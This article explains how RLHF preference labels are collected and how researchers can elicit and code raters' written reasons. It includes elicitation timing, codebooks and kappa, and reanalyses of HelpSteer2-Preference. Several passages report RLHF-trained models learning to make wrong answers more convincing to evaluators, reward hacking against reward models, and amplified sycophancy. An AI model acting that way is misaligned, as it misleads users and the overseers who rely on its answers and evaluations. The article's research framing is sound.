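# Asking raters to write down their reasons: what it reveals about the heuristics behind preference labels

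## What a preference label records and what a written reason can add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks that a program cannot easily grade, such as writing summaries, advice and explanations. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

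A preference label records which of two answers a rater (many papers say annotator or labeler) chose, and sometimes how strongly the rater preferred it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, raters chose among three degrees of preference in each direction, from "slightly better" to "much better", and could not call two usable answers equal. Such a label doesn't show whether the rater looked up the facts or went by the answer's length, fluency or confident tone. Some projects therefore also ask for a rationale, a written reason for the label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) requires a short explanation of each ranking, typically 10 to 50 words.

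### From choices to a trained model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave an early demonstration of the procedure on a language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their raters read a text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. (Later projects mostly show two answers.) The researchers then fitted a reward model to the picks: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For two answers the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

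P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 1.1 predicts that three raters in four will choose A. Fitting means adjusting r until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. Nothing about the rater enters the formula except the choice and, in some variants, its strength.

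In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by a number β, for drifting from the original model. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful text without this penalty, it produced ungrammatical strings of happy words.

Training of this kind can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the idealized case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers three times in four. The fitted reward gap is then ln 3, and training raises the odds of the longer answer ninefold if β is 0.5 and 81-fold if β is 0.25. Real training only approximates this, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026)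 cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

### Why a model ends up long-winded or confidently wrong

A model trained with RLHF may be long-winded or state falsehoods confidently. Perhaps raters wanted such answers. Tastes differ, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If so, the labels accurately record what raters preferred, and a developer who dislikes the result is objecting to the raters' taste or to the instructions they received.

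But perhaps raters wanted correct answers and misjudged which ones were correct. Checking a claim takes time, and a rater under pressure may fall back on a heuristic, a quick rule that replaces a harder judgment, such as assuming that the longer answer is more accurate. These heuristics rely on surface cues that a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, fluency, formatting and an assertive tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter it.

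Alternatively, the fault may lie in the reward model rather than the raters. Because it has seen a limited number of choices, it can give high scores to answers that no rater would pick, and training will push the language model towards those answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classes this as a form of reward hacking. Its experiment used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose as training moved the model away from its starting point, then declined. The flaw may be unrelated to anything raters care about. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes reward models that favor the writing style of particular model families, which can steer training towards familiar phrasing at the expense of quality.

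Researchers can test for a faulty reward model by showing the trained model's answers to people. If people reject answers that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is at fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it gets in training. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. After RLHF with a reward model that the researchers had trained on general chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. So the training made wrong answers more convincing to people, not just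 higher-scoring under the reward model. Taste can't explain the approvals, because the evaluators were judging correctness and were paid more for getting it right.

Ordinary preference labels come without that arrangement. The rater states an overall preference, and then wanting a long answer and being misled by one look the same. A little algebra makes the point. Let C be the actual correctness of an answer and L its length. A rater cares about correctness with weight a, likes length for its own sake with weight d, and overestimates correctness by k for each unit of length. The value she puts on the answer is

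a(C + kL) + dL = aC + (ak + d)L

Her choices depend on k and d only through the sum ak + d. When a = 1, a rater who likes length and is never misled by it (d = 0.5, k = 0) chooses A exactly as often on every pair as a rater who doesn't like length but is misled by it (d = 0, k = 0.5). Collecting another million labels would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't help tell the two raters apart.

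The technical literature treats this as a problem of identifiability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable if a different one would produce exactly the same feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a more encouraging result, that unlimited comparisons determine the difference in total reward between any two options. But this result assumes that choices follow the rater's real preferences apart from random noise, and a steady error such as k violates that assumption. Choosing the simplest explanation will not solve the problem either, if the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) is right.

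Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizing model on 60,000 comparisons, and it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its output to human summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The model may have copied because that was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and when the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source, they found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. Raters may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick substitute for checking accuracy. The researchers leaned towards this second explanation, because accuracy alone did not explain why raters would rank the copies above human summaries. Each label recorded only the number of the chosen summary, so the labels could not show which explanation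 was right. One of the researchers' proposals for later work was to ask raters to describe in words what was wrong with a summary. Two raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems exist.

The same ambiguity appears in work on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is mistaken. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove for an idealized reward model that if raters favor agreeing answers over correcting ones, the reward will too, and training then amplifies this bias. They suggest two possible reasons for the raters' bias. A rater may favor the agreeing answer because it feels supportive, even though she knows the user is wrong, or she may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are the cause, it should help to have someone other than the person who asked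 the question label the answers, but this would help much less if raters are rewarding kindness.

### Three raters and the time in Singapore

Suppose a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The question comes from the rating guideline that Wang and colleagues published, which pairs it with two wrong answers, 8 pm and 10 pm, to illustrate when a rater should reject both. In this invented version, answer A gives 8 pm in a confident paragraph about time zones, while answer B says only "5 am the next day, or 4 am during daylight saving time." B is right, but three raters choose A.

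The reward model receives the same label, A over B, from all three raters. The usual quality checks would not catch the problem. Wang and colleagues discard pairs on which raters are far apart, so their filter would keep any three votes for A, whatever their strengths. Agreement does little to guard against errors that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about strain from working conditions, which may bias many raters in the same direction, and it applies equally to a shared bias toward long answers.

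The strength of each label would help a little. Under the guideline, a rater should mark "slightly better" only if the answers do not differ in correctness, so that mark on A would be weak evidence that the rater saw no factual difference between 8 pm and 5 am. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers set the "slightly better" labels aside for testing because they were so inconsistent.

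Now suppose that each rater had to give a reason. The first writes "more detailed". This is true of A and suggests that a surface cue played a part, but we can't tell from it why she valued the detail. She may enjoy full explanations and not have considered whether the time was right (d in the algebra above), or she may have taken the detail as a sign that the writer knew the subject (k). She was not following the guideline closely, since it puts correctness above presentation and gives ties to the shorter answer, but we can infer little else from her reason.

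The second rater's reason, "More accurate", suggests that he misjudged the answers. He gives accuracy as his criterion but is wrong about which answer is more accurate. He may have made a mistake doing the sum in his head, half remembered a time difference, or believed the answer that sounded more confident. Only the last of these is a heuristic about tone, so a researcher who counted every false "more accurate" as evidence of one would overcount. He may also have written the phrase as a stock reason because the guideline ranks correctness high.

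The third rater's "I looked it up and A is right" is a reported check. It looks like the most careful of the reasons, but its conclusion is false. Singapore is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in winter and 15 in summer. Even someone who subtracted that difference by mistake, instead of adding it, would get 9 or 10 pm, not 8. She may have misread a page or trusted a bad one. She may also not have looked at all, and said she did because the guideline tells raters to search the internet when unsure. If she did search, telling her to check facts would not help, since she already does.

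The three labels all record the same fact, but the reasons at least give a researcher something to follow up. This benefit may be limited to diagnosis. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a justification before naming the better answer, and others only to name the better answer. The models that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the others scored 90.0. The researchers caution that their dataset was small and its justifications were free-form.

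### The reason on the form and the reason for the choice

The usefulness of what the three raters wrote depends partly on whether their stated reasons produced their choices. The rater who wrote "more accurate" may have picked A within seconds because it looked thorough, then chosen a more respectable word to explain it. People can misreport their reasons without meaning to deceive.

The second is whether asking for a reason changed the choice. A rater who knows she will be asked for a reason may run a check she would otherwise have skipped. Or she may lean towards the answer that is easier to defend in a sentence, and A, with its paragraph on time zones, gives her more to cite than B does.

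Asking raters for reasons might lead them to make choices they wouldn't have made on an ordinary form. Even truthful reasons would then reveal little about the labels that companies collect without asking for any. If the request doesn't change their choices, the labels are typical, but raters might still make up their explanations afterwards, in which case the reasons don't show how they chose.

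## How and when to ask raters for their reasons

Whether asking for reasons affects a rater's choice depends largely on when she sees the request. She can think aloud while she reads the two answers, write a reason before she chooses, or choose first and explain after the software has locked her label.

### Before, during or after the choice

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of what people can report about their own thinking. Short-term memory holds what people are currently attending to, perhaps four items at a time. People can report these items directly. They can also report some of what they attended to earlier, if it reached long-term memory and they can retrieve it. They can't report what they never attended to, such as the steps involved in recognizing a face or doing something so familiar that it has become automatic, because only the result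 enters short-term memory. For example, a person adding 3 and 4 can report "7" but no steps, while a person multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can also report intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 times 45.

A rater who thinks "this one is longer" and chooses that answer for its length can say so. Another rater may glance at the long answer and find it thorough without thinking about its length. She can report that impression but not its cause, and if a researcher presses her for the cause, she will have to infer one. Ericsson and Simon attribute many of the inaccurate reports in earlier experiments to requests of this kind. So even if no rater mentions length, it may still have influenced them.

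Raters forget the least of their reasoning when they think aloud while deciding. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who did this produced more material, and more insight into the steps of the decision, than people who reported afterwards. According to Ericsson and Simon, saying thoughts that are already in mind may slow people down but doesn't change what they do. Explaining those thoughts can change it, because people then have to bring in considerations they might otherwise have ignored. Raters should therefore be asked to say whatever comes to mind without justifying it. Even then, thinking aloud may affect their decisions. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) found that it altered performance on a task where the theory predicted no effect, and recommends comparison with a silent group. Thinking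 aloud also requires recording and transcription, so it suits a pilot with a few raters better than a large labeling project.

If the rater has to write down a reason before choosing, she may then pick whichever answer that reason supports. A developer who wants more careful labels might welcome this, but it's the worst option for studying how raters ordinarily choose.

A request for reasons that appears after the label is locked cannot change that label, provided the form has no back button. Some raters will notice a mistake as they write, and the form can let them enter a second choice as long as the software keeps the first. But after one or two requests, a rater knows that more are coming, and she may read the next pair while thinking about what she will write. Russo and colleagues call this anticipatory reactivity. Some of their participants reported their thoughts only after solving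 each problem, but knew in advance that they would have to, and their performance still changed on some tasks. The researchers suggest that people may try harder when they expect someone to examine their reasoning, or may memorize a few details to have something to say. Strictly, only a rater's first request comes as a surprise, and only if nobody mentioned it in the instructions or the consent form.

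The request should also come soon after the choice. Ericsson and Simon note that a few seconds of other mental work, such as repeatedly subtracting 7, can wipe out the contents of short-term memory. If the separate scales for correctness, clarity and so on that many rating forms include come between the choice and the request, they disrupt the rater's memory of her reason and also supply her with words for it. Waiting until the end of the session is worse, because people asked how they did a long series of tasks may describe how one ought to do them rather than how they did them.

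### Free text, checklist or highlighting

Raters given a checklist of reasons, such as "more accurate", "more detailed" and "better tone", can tick a box without remembering why they preferred a response. Ericsson and Simon imagine three ways a researcher could learn that someone solved a problem by way of a subgoal X. He could ask, "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and she says yes, he could ask whether she used any subgoals and she names X, or he could ask nothing specific and she mentions X while describing what she did. He learns the same thing each time, but the first answer is the weakest evidence because she could say yes without remembering anything.

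A checklist box marked "more accurate" works like the yes-or-no question. A rater can tick it without having considered accuracy, whereas the rater who wrote those words about the Singapore answers at least had to think of them. If a rater's real reason isn't on the list, he will probably tick something close to it, and the data won't show that he did. An "other" box helps only a little, because it is the only option that involves typing.

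Still, a checklist takes seconds, gives every rater the same categories and saves the researcher from sorting free text. It makes most sense late in a project, once researchers have learned from free-text answers what kinds of reasons raters give. If a study uses both, the free-text question should come first. Even then, raters will have learned the list after a few pairs, so it is safer to give the checklist to different people or keep it for the end of the session.

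Free text doesn't suggest reasons to the rater, but it lets her decide how precise to be. "More helpful" would fit almost any winning answer. It is quick to write and nobody can show that it is false, so a rater paid by the item has little incentive to write anything else. People may also censor themselves when they write. For example, a rater who would admit aloud that she had only skimmed an answer may not want to type it. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which written responses differed markedly from spoken ones in number and character, and writing was associated with more evaluation and censorship.

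Highlighting avoids some of the vagueness. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected highlights from 744 people, each of whom labeled about ten short texts. For two sets of sentences, participants judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative and marked every word they saw as evidence. For a set of common-sense questions, they marked each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. The researchers chose this second wording to get short, precise highlights.

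A highlight on "8 pm" would at least show that the rater considered the time relevant. But she can't highlight something missing from an answer, and length and tone belong to the whole answer rather than to any one passage. Jakobsen and colleagues had a similar problem with neutral sentences, where it was unclear what would count as evidence. They left these sentences out of their material but still let participants call a sentence neutral, so that nobody had to mark a sentiment they didn't see. A preference form likewise needs a "nothing in particular" option. A few written words alongside the highlight can cover omissions, length and tone. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) combined highlights with written comments to study how people judge the fairness of short texts.

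### What the question should say

Asking "Why did you choose this?" presupposes that the rater had a reason and encourages her to defend her choice. She can answer from general knowledge of what makes an answer good, without remembering what she just did. "What, if anything, did you check, and how?" is a question about something that either happened or didn't. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about particular events for the same reason. They cite interviewers who asked pilots returning from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt acutely disoriented, then describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

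Asking raters "how" is useful because it prompts them to give details that someone else can test. If the rater who wrote "I looked it up" had added that she searched for the time in Singapore and read 8 pm on the first page she opened, a researcher could repeat the search. A rater could invent such details, but that takes more effort, and a check may expose the lie.

The question about checking has faults of its own. It passes over every reason that has nothing to do with facts. It also hints that raters ought to check, so some will claim that they did and others will start doing so on the next pair. "If anything" makes it easier to admit to having checked nothing, but the hint remains. An open question should therefore come first, on a separate screen. A prompt along these lines might read:

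> *Screen 1.* You chose answer A. What was going through your mind as you decided? A few words are enough. If you don't remember, write "don't remember".
>
> *Screen 2.* Before you chose, what, if anything, did you check, and how? If you checked nothing, write "nothing". This will not affect your pay.

The question is about what the rater had in mind, because she may be able to recall that even though she may never have known what caused her choice. The words "Before you chose" exclude any search she ran after seeing the question. The sentence about pay has to be true, because if a project rejects work when raters admit to checking nothing, many will soon report checks they didn't make. Neither screen gives an example of a good reason, because some raters would copy it.

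### Cost, and how often to ask

Most of the available timings are for speaking rather than typing. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, thinking aloud raised the average time for an anagram from 14.2 to 20.4 seconds (44%) and for a choice between two gambles from 33.8 to 41.2 seconds (22%). Explaining takes longer. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of clinical judgment in which psychologists took two or three times as long when they had to talk through their judgments and answer an experimenter's questions about them. Arzberger and colleagues' participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two rounds of judging and reflecting, which came to about £4.80 each at £9 an hour. That is near the upper end of what a project might pay, since the participants also had to describe their social identity and how it affected their judgments.

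Asking for reasons on every label, rather than on a random tenth, usually isn't worth ten times the price. Suppose a written reason takes one extra minute and raters earn $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Reasons for 10,000 labels would then cost about $2,330 and take 167 hours of raters' time, while reasons for a random tenth would cost about $233. If 30% of the reasons mention detail, the smaller sample would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, and the full set to within about 1. Both margins assume that the reasons are independent, but each rater has favorite phrases, so the true margins are wider.

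Asking for a reason with every label makes sense when each reason will be used individually, for instance if a second person will read it before accepting the label. But raters will then expect the question every time. If they are asked about a random tenth of their labels, they know only that the question might come, which probably weakens the effect on their choices without removing it. A clean comparison therefore requires raters who are never asked. With a large pool of raters, a study could instead ask each person once, without warning, at a random point in the session. Three hundred raters would yield only 300 reasons, but each reason would explain a choice made without expecting the question.

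The software should pick which items to ask about at random, after the label is locked. If researchers ask only about choices that look wrong, raters will soon work out that a question means a mistake. The items should also come from the whole session. Ericsson and Simon hold that practice makes the steps of a task automatic and so harder to report. If so, a rater's reason for her two-hundredth pair may contain more guesswork than her reason for the fifth.

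Making the box optional adds little work, but researchers then can't control who gives reasons or for which pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants add a note explaining each choice, and the participant left none in either of the two examples it prints in full. Two examples are too few to show how often people skipped the box. Raters who fill in an optional box may differ from the rest, perhaps by being more conscientious or having a stronger preference on that pair.

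### Whose label, and what stays on the screen

Jakobsen and colleagues let participants explain their own labels. They note that researchers usually collected highlights by giving people the official label and asking for the evidence. They chose not to do this partly because people often go wrong when they explain someone else's choice, and partly because an assigned label may reflect the intuitions of one social group more than another's.

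The objection is stronger for a study of heuristics. A newcomer who is told that someone preferred the 8 pm answer can only guess at the reason, because she has no memory of choosing it. She may still make an excellent case for the answer. But if she thinks the label is wrong, the reasons she gives may not be why anyone in the study would prefer that answer.

Even the person who made a choice may reconstruct her reasons rather than remember them if she can still see the material. Russo and colleagues compared people who reported their thoughts with only their own solution in view and people who saw the problem again. Those who saw only their solution reported 25% fewer thoughts on mental addition than people who thought aloud, and 74% fewer on visual puzzles, evidently because they had forgotten a good deal. Those who saw the addition problem again reported 13.3 thoughts per problem, compared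 with 10.1 for people who thought aloud. The researchers suspect that some of them were redoing the sum and reporting the new steps as memories, and they advise against showing the problem again.

The risk with two pages of prose looks similar to the risk with a column of figures. A rater who still has both answers on the screen can easily find merits in A that she hadn't noticed before. Showing only the chosen answer doesn't solve this and creates another problem, because a preference is a comparison. She may have picked A because B seemed curt, and with B gone she is more likely to write about A's merits.

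A reasonable compromise is to hide both answers while raters respond to the open question and the question about checking, then show both again for highlighting. A reason that a rater gives only after seeing the answers again may still be genuine, but the researcher has more cause to treat it as an afterthought.

### When the text is not the rater's reason

Some raters will fill the box without giving a reason. This is easiest to spot when one rater repeats a stock phrase, such as "clearer and more informative", for many pairs. A researcher can check whether the reason fits a different pair equally well. If it does, it carries almost no information about the original choice, though it may still be sincere.

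Other raters borrow their wording from the instructions, as the one who wrote "more accurate" about the Singapore answers may have done. One sign of this is that a rater's wording changes as soon as the guidelines do, but their choices stay the same.

Minimum lengths lead raters to pad their reasons. They restate the user's question, make one point twice, or stop just past the limit. A ten-word minimum would also rule out a useful answer like "I looked it up and A is right", which has eight words. Short statements can carry a lot of information. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people learned to sort items by a hidden rule, then wrote down what they thought the rule was. Their descriptions averaged about eight words, yet strangers who used them sorted the items in much the same way as the writers had.

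Reasons written by a chatbot are harder to catch because they can be fluent, specific and suited to the pair of answers. They have the same defect as a newcomer's explanation of someone else's label, since the chatbot has the rater's choice but no record of how the rater made it. A chatbot tends to list real differences between the answers, so a study could report that raters compared the answers carefully when they had barely read them. In some cases the chatbot will also have made the choice.

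Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) studied workers who summarized texts on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It concluded that they widely used language models, based on a classifier trained to tell human summaries from machine-written ones. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, reports that around 30% of participants used a language model in its own test, and that simple countermeasures cut this by almost half. But it deliberately chose a task that made AI attractive, and says the task was not typical of its platform. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports up to 24% for one study, and notes that classifiers, behavioral signs and participants' admissions led to different estimates.

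Other figures are much lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of around 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as probably containing machine-written text, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap between suppliers is a reason not to assume that someone else's rate applies to your own raters. The task must matter too. Few people would open a chatbot to write six words about why they liked an answer, but a compulsory paragraph is much closer to the summarizing tasks that produced the high figures.

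This is another argument for short answers and no minimum length. The form can also record how many keys the rater pressed and whether she pasted anything, since a 60-word reason entered with four keystrokes wasn't typed. That will miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's text. Some projects block pasting, but a rater who looked something up may want to paste the page's address, which is the best evidence she could give that she checked.

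## How to code the reasons

Coding sorts written reasons into categories that researchers can count. Coders read each rationale and mark which categories, or codes, apply to it, such as "mentions length". The codebook lists the codes and their definitions. A feature's mention rate is the share of rationales that name it.

### Drafting the codebook

Two people can begin by reading about 100 rationales, from many raters and many kinds of prompt, and noting every sort of reason they find. They group these reasons into codes and write a definition for each. Then each person codes a new batch without consulting the other. They measure how often they agreed, revise the definitions that led to disagreements, and try again on another batch. They code the rest only when their agreement is good enough.

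In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) read several hundred explanations that language models gave for preferring one literary passage to another before settling on their codes. A study of heuristics should also have codes for length and tone, even if nobody in the first batch mentions them, because a count of zero is still a result.

Each code needs an example and a counterexample, meaning a rationale that looks as if it belongs but doesn't. The counterexample is usually more useful, since coders rarely disagree about the clear cases. Four codes cover most of what a study of heuristics needs:

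| Code | What the coder records | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature named | Each quality the rater mentions: correctness, detail, length, clarity, formatting, tone, following instructions, other | "A explains more" (detail) | "A is better" (no feature) |
| Answer favored | Whether that feature counts for A, for B or for neither | "B is too curt" (tone, favors A) | "Both are correct, but A is clearer" (correctness favors neither) |
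| Specific claim | Whether the rater points to something in the answers that another reader could find | "B doesn't show how it got 5 am" | "A is more helpful" |
| Reported check | Whether the rater says that she verified something, and what or how | "I searched for the time in Singapore" | "A is more accurate" |

A rationale can name several features, and each gets its own entry. "Longer than I wanted, but correct" gets one entry for length, against the chosen answer, and one for correctness, in its favor. Correctness, detail and length need separate codes even though raters often treat them as one. The study aims to find out whether raters use one as a stand-in for another, and a combined code would hide that.

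The codebook also needs a separate code for whether raters say they checked the facts. A rater who writes "more accurate" gives correctness as the criterion but may not have checked it. If the only code is for correctness, raters who searched and raters who went by tone are coded the same way, and a high count will look like evidence of careful fact-checking.

Coders will need to decide whether some borderline reasons count as checks. "I added the hours up" does, because working something out is a way of verifying it. "I know Singapore is ahead of us" is something the rater already believed, and "I read both twice" describes only reading, so neither counts. If the form asks directly what the rater checked, coders should also distinguish a rater who writes "nothing" from one who doesn't mention checking, since someone who answers only an open question may have checked and not thought it worth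 saying.

### Coding the three Singapore reasons

The feature in "more detailed" is detail, and the reason favors A. It isn't specific, because the rater doesn't say which details she liked, and she doesn't report checking anything. "More accurate" gets the same codes, except that the feature is correctness.

"I looked it up and A is right" also names correctness and favors A. Here the coder marks a reported check, because the rater says how she verified the answer. Coders might disagree about whether the claim is specific, since the time is the obvious thing for A to be right about but the rater never mentions it. The codebook needs a rule for this, and the safer one is to code only what the rater wrote, which makes the claim not specific. Coders who fill gaps from their own reading of the answers will credit raters with thoughts they may not have had. For the same reason, it is better to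 show coders the rationale and the label but not the two answers.

None of these codes records that all three raters were wrong. Haverals and Martin likewise told their coders to record what an explanation claimed without checking it. In one case, a model preferred a haiku because it "adheres to the syllable structure", though that poem had four lines and the rejected one had the correct 5, 7 and 5 syllables. A coder would still code the explanation as an appeal to formal rules in favor of the chosen poem.

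Coders should not know which answer is correct, because they might treat a mistaken rater's reasons less charitably. They should also not know which version of the form a rater saw, or they may find the differences they expect. For pairs with a known correct answer, the researcher can add that answer after coding and count how often raters gave "more accurate" as a reason for choosing the wrong one.

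### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, separately read 200 rationales and mark those that contain a reported check. Both mark 30 and leave 140 unmarked. Ana alone marks 20, and Ben alone marks 10. They agree on 170 of 200, so their observed agreement is 0.85.

That sounds high, but most rationales contain no check, and two people who mostly say no will often agree by luck. Ana said yes to 50 rationales (25%) and Ben to 40 (20%). If they had handed out those answers at random, both would have said yes with probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and no with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. So the agreement to expect by chance is 0.65. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond this:

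κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors had no evidence for these boundaries. With a sample of 200, the margin of error here is about 0.14 either way, which is too wide to tell which label applies.

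It is more useful to check how much the coders' disagreement changes the result. At least one coder found a mention of checking in 60 rationales, but both found it in only 30 of these. The mention rate is therefore 15% if both coders must agree and 30% if one is enough. That range is too wide to be much use to a researcher who wants to know how many raters report checking.

Ana and Ben should now go through their 30 disagreements. They might find that Ana counted statements like "I know Singapore is ahead of us" and Ben didn't, in which case one sentence in the codebook would fix most of the problem. They then need new rationales for the next test, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones. They should publish the kappa from before any discussion, because coders who have talked through every disagreement will agree completely, whatever the quality of the codebook.

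Kappa also depends on how common a code is. Suppose Ana and Ben again agree on 170 of 200, but both say yes to only 5 and each alone says yes to 15. Each has now said yes to 10%, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.17. Something like this happened to Haverals and Martin when two people coded 98 pairs of explanations. The coders agreed 74% of the time on whether an explanation appealed to novelty, yet kappa was only 0.27. Both saw such an appeal in just 19 of the 196 explanations. Researchers should therefore give the raw agreement and the counts next to kappa, and do so for each code, since an average can conceal one that doesn't work. (For more than two coders, or where some codes are missing, Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job.)

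### Recording direction as well as mention

Haverals and Martin used six criteria: adherence to a formal rule, particular words and sounds, natural voice, clarity, novelty, and fit with the genre. For each criterion that an explanation mentioned, the coder scored each passage +1 for praise, 0 for a neutral mention or −1 for criticism, and had to copy out a short phrase as evidence. The researchers swapped the authors' names on the passages, and they needed these scores to find cases where a model then used the same criterion to favor the other passage.

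Separate scores record more information than the "answer favored" code. "A is well explained and B is vague" and "A is well explained" both favor A, but only the first shows what the rater thought of B. A project that has time for the extra work might use separate scores, because a rater who rejects short answers may be following a different rule from one who seeks out long ones. The evidence phrase is worth copying in any project. Copying it takes seconds, makes disagreements easier to resolve, and discourages coders from relying on a general impression.

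The two human coders agreed much more closely on a criterion's direction than on whether it was present. Kappa for presence ranged from 0.27 for novelty to 0.71 for formal rules and for words and sounds. When both coders saw a criterion, kappa for its direction was between 0.88 and 0.96. The same pattern is likely in a study of preference labels, since a rater who names a feature usually makes clear whether she liked it. The codebook's authors should therefore spend most of their effort on the boundaries between features.

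### Two ways of coding HelpSteer2-Preference

The Nvidia dataset described earlier shows how much the coding method matters. A contractor, Scale AI, gave each pair of answers to three to five raters. They first scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose between them and wrote a justification. The guidelines ranked the criteria for choosing, with following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters had little guidance on how to write the justifications beyond the samples in the guidelines. The justifications averaged four sentences, or about 100 words.

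Wang and colleagues coded one justification for each pair, 6,618 in all, chosen at random from those written by raters whose label matched the overall verdict. Their mention rates therefore exclude the reasons given by outvoted raters. In the Singapore example, they would exclude a fourth rater who looked up the time and chose B. The researchers also dropped the 7.6% of justifications that never said which answer was better, including some that called the two equal.

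Nvidia's researchers first searched for keywords. They listed the 500 most frequent words in the justifications, picked out by hand those related to each of the five scales, and counted the justifications that contained them. Then, for each justification, they asked one of Nvidia's language models a yes-or-no question about each quality.

| Quality | Share found by keywords | Share found by language model |
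|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Both methods rank helpfulness and correctness well ahead of the other attributes and complexity last, but the model's rates are five to thirteen times as high as the keyword rates. Much of the gap must come from paraphrase. For example, "A says 8 pm but it should be 5 am" is plainly about correctness but contains none of the correctness keywords. Keyword matching can also overcount. The correctness list includes "understand", so a rater who found an answer "easier to understand" would be counted as mentioning correctness.

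The language model's figures are also poorly suited to a study of heuristics, because of how the researchers worded the questions. They asked the model whether a justification discussed "the correctness or completeness" of the answers, so it could answer yes for "A covers more", which doesn't address whether A is true. Combining correctness and completeness fits the guidelines, which treat an incomplete answer as less correct, but a study of heuristics has to separate them. The verbosity question also covered succinctness, so the 23.6% includes raters who liked a long answer and raters who disliked one.

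A justification can also discuss a quality that didn't decide the choice. One sample justification in the guidelines says that two answers about photosynthesis are both correct, then prefers one for its style, formatting and additional facts. The model would presumably have counted this justification under correctness. Using the codebook above, a coder would record that correctness favored neither answer.

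The researchers didn't ask the model about checks that raters reported making, so the analysis can't show how many raters said they had searched the internet. The dataset is public, so anyone could code it for these checks.

The model also checked the justifications for 24 other qualities from an earlier study of sycophancy. Only 5.9% of justifications mentioned style, such as how friendly, engaging or persuasive an answer was, and 0.3% mentioned an authoritative or assertive tone. A sycophantic quality, such as agreeing with the beliefs expressed in the prompt, appeared in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute these low rates to their guidance, which told raters to focus on substance. The guidance may well explain why raters rarely wrote about tone, but a low mention rate doesn't prove that tone had little influence, because a rater swayed by a confident tone can sincerely write "more accurate".

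The 5.9% also depends on what counts as style. The model classified 38.0% of justifications as discussing how well written the answers were, but the researchers grouped these with helpfulness, and they grouped structure (13.5%) with coherence. For someone interested in whether raters judge by fluency, the 38.0% is the more relevant figure.

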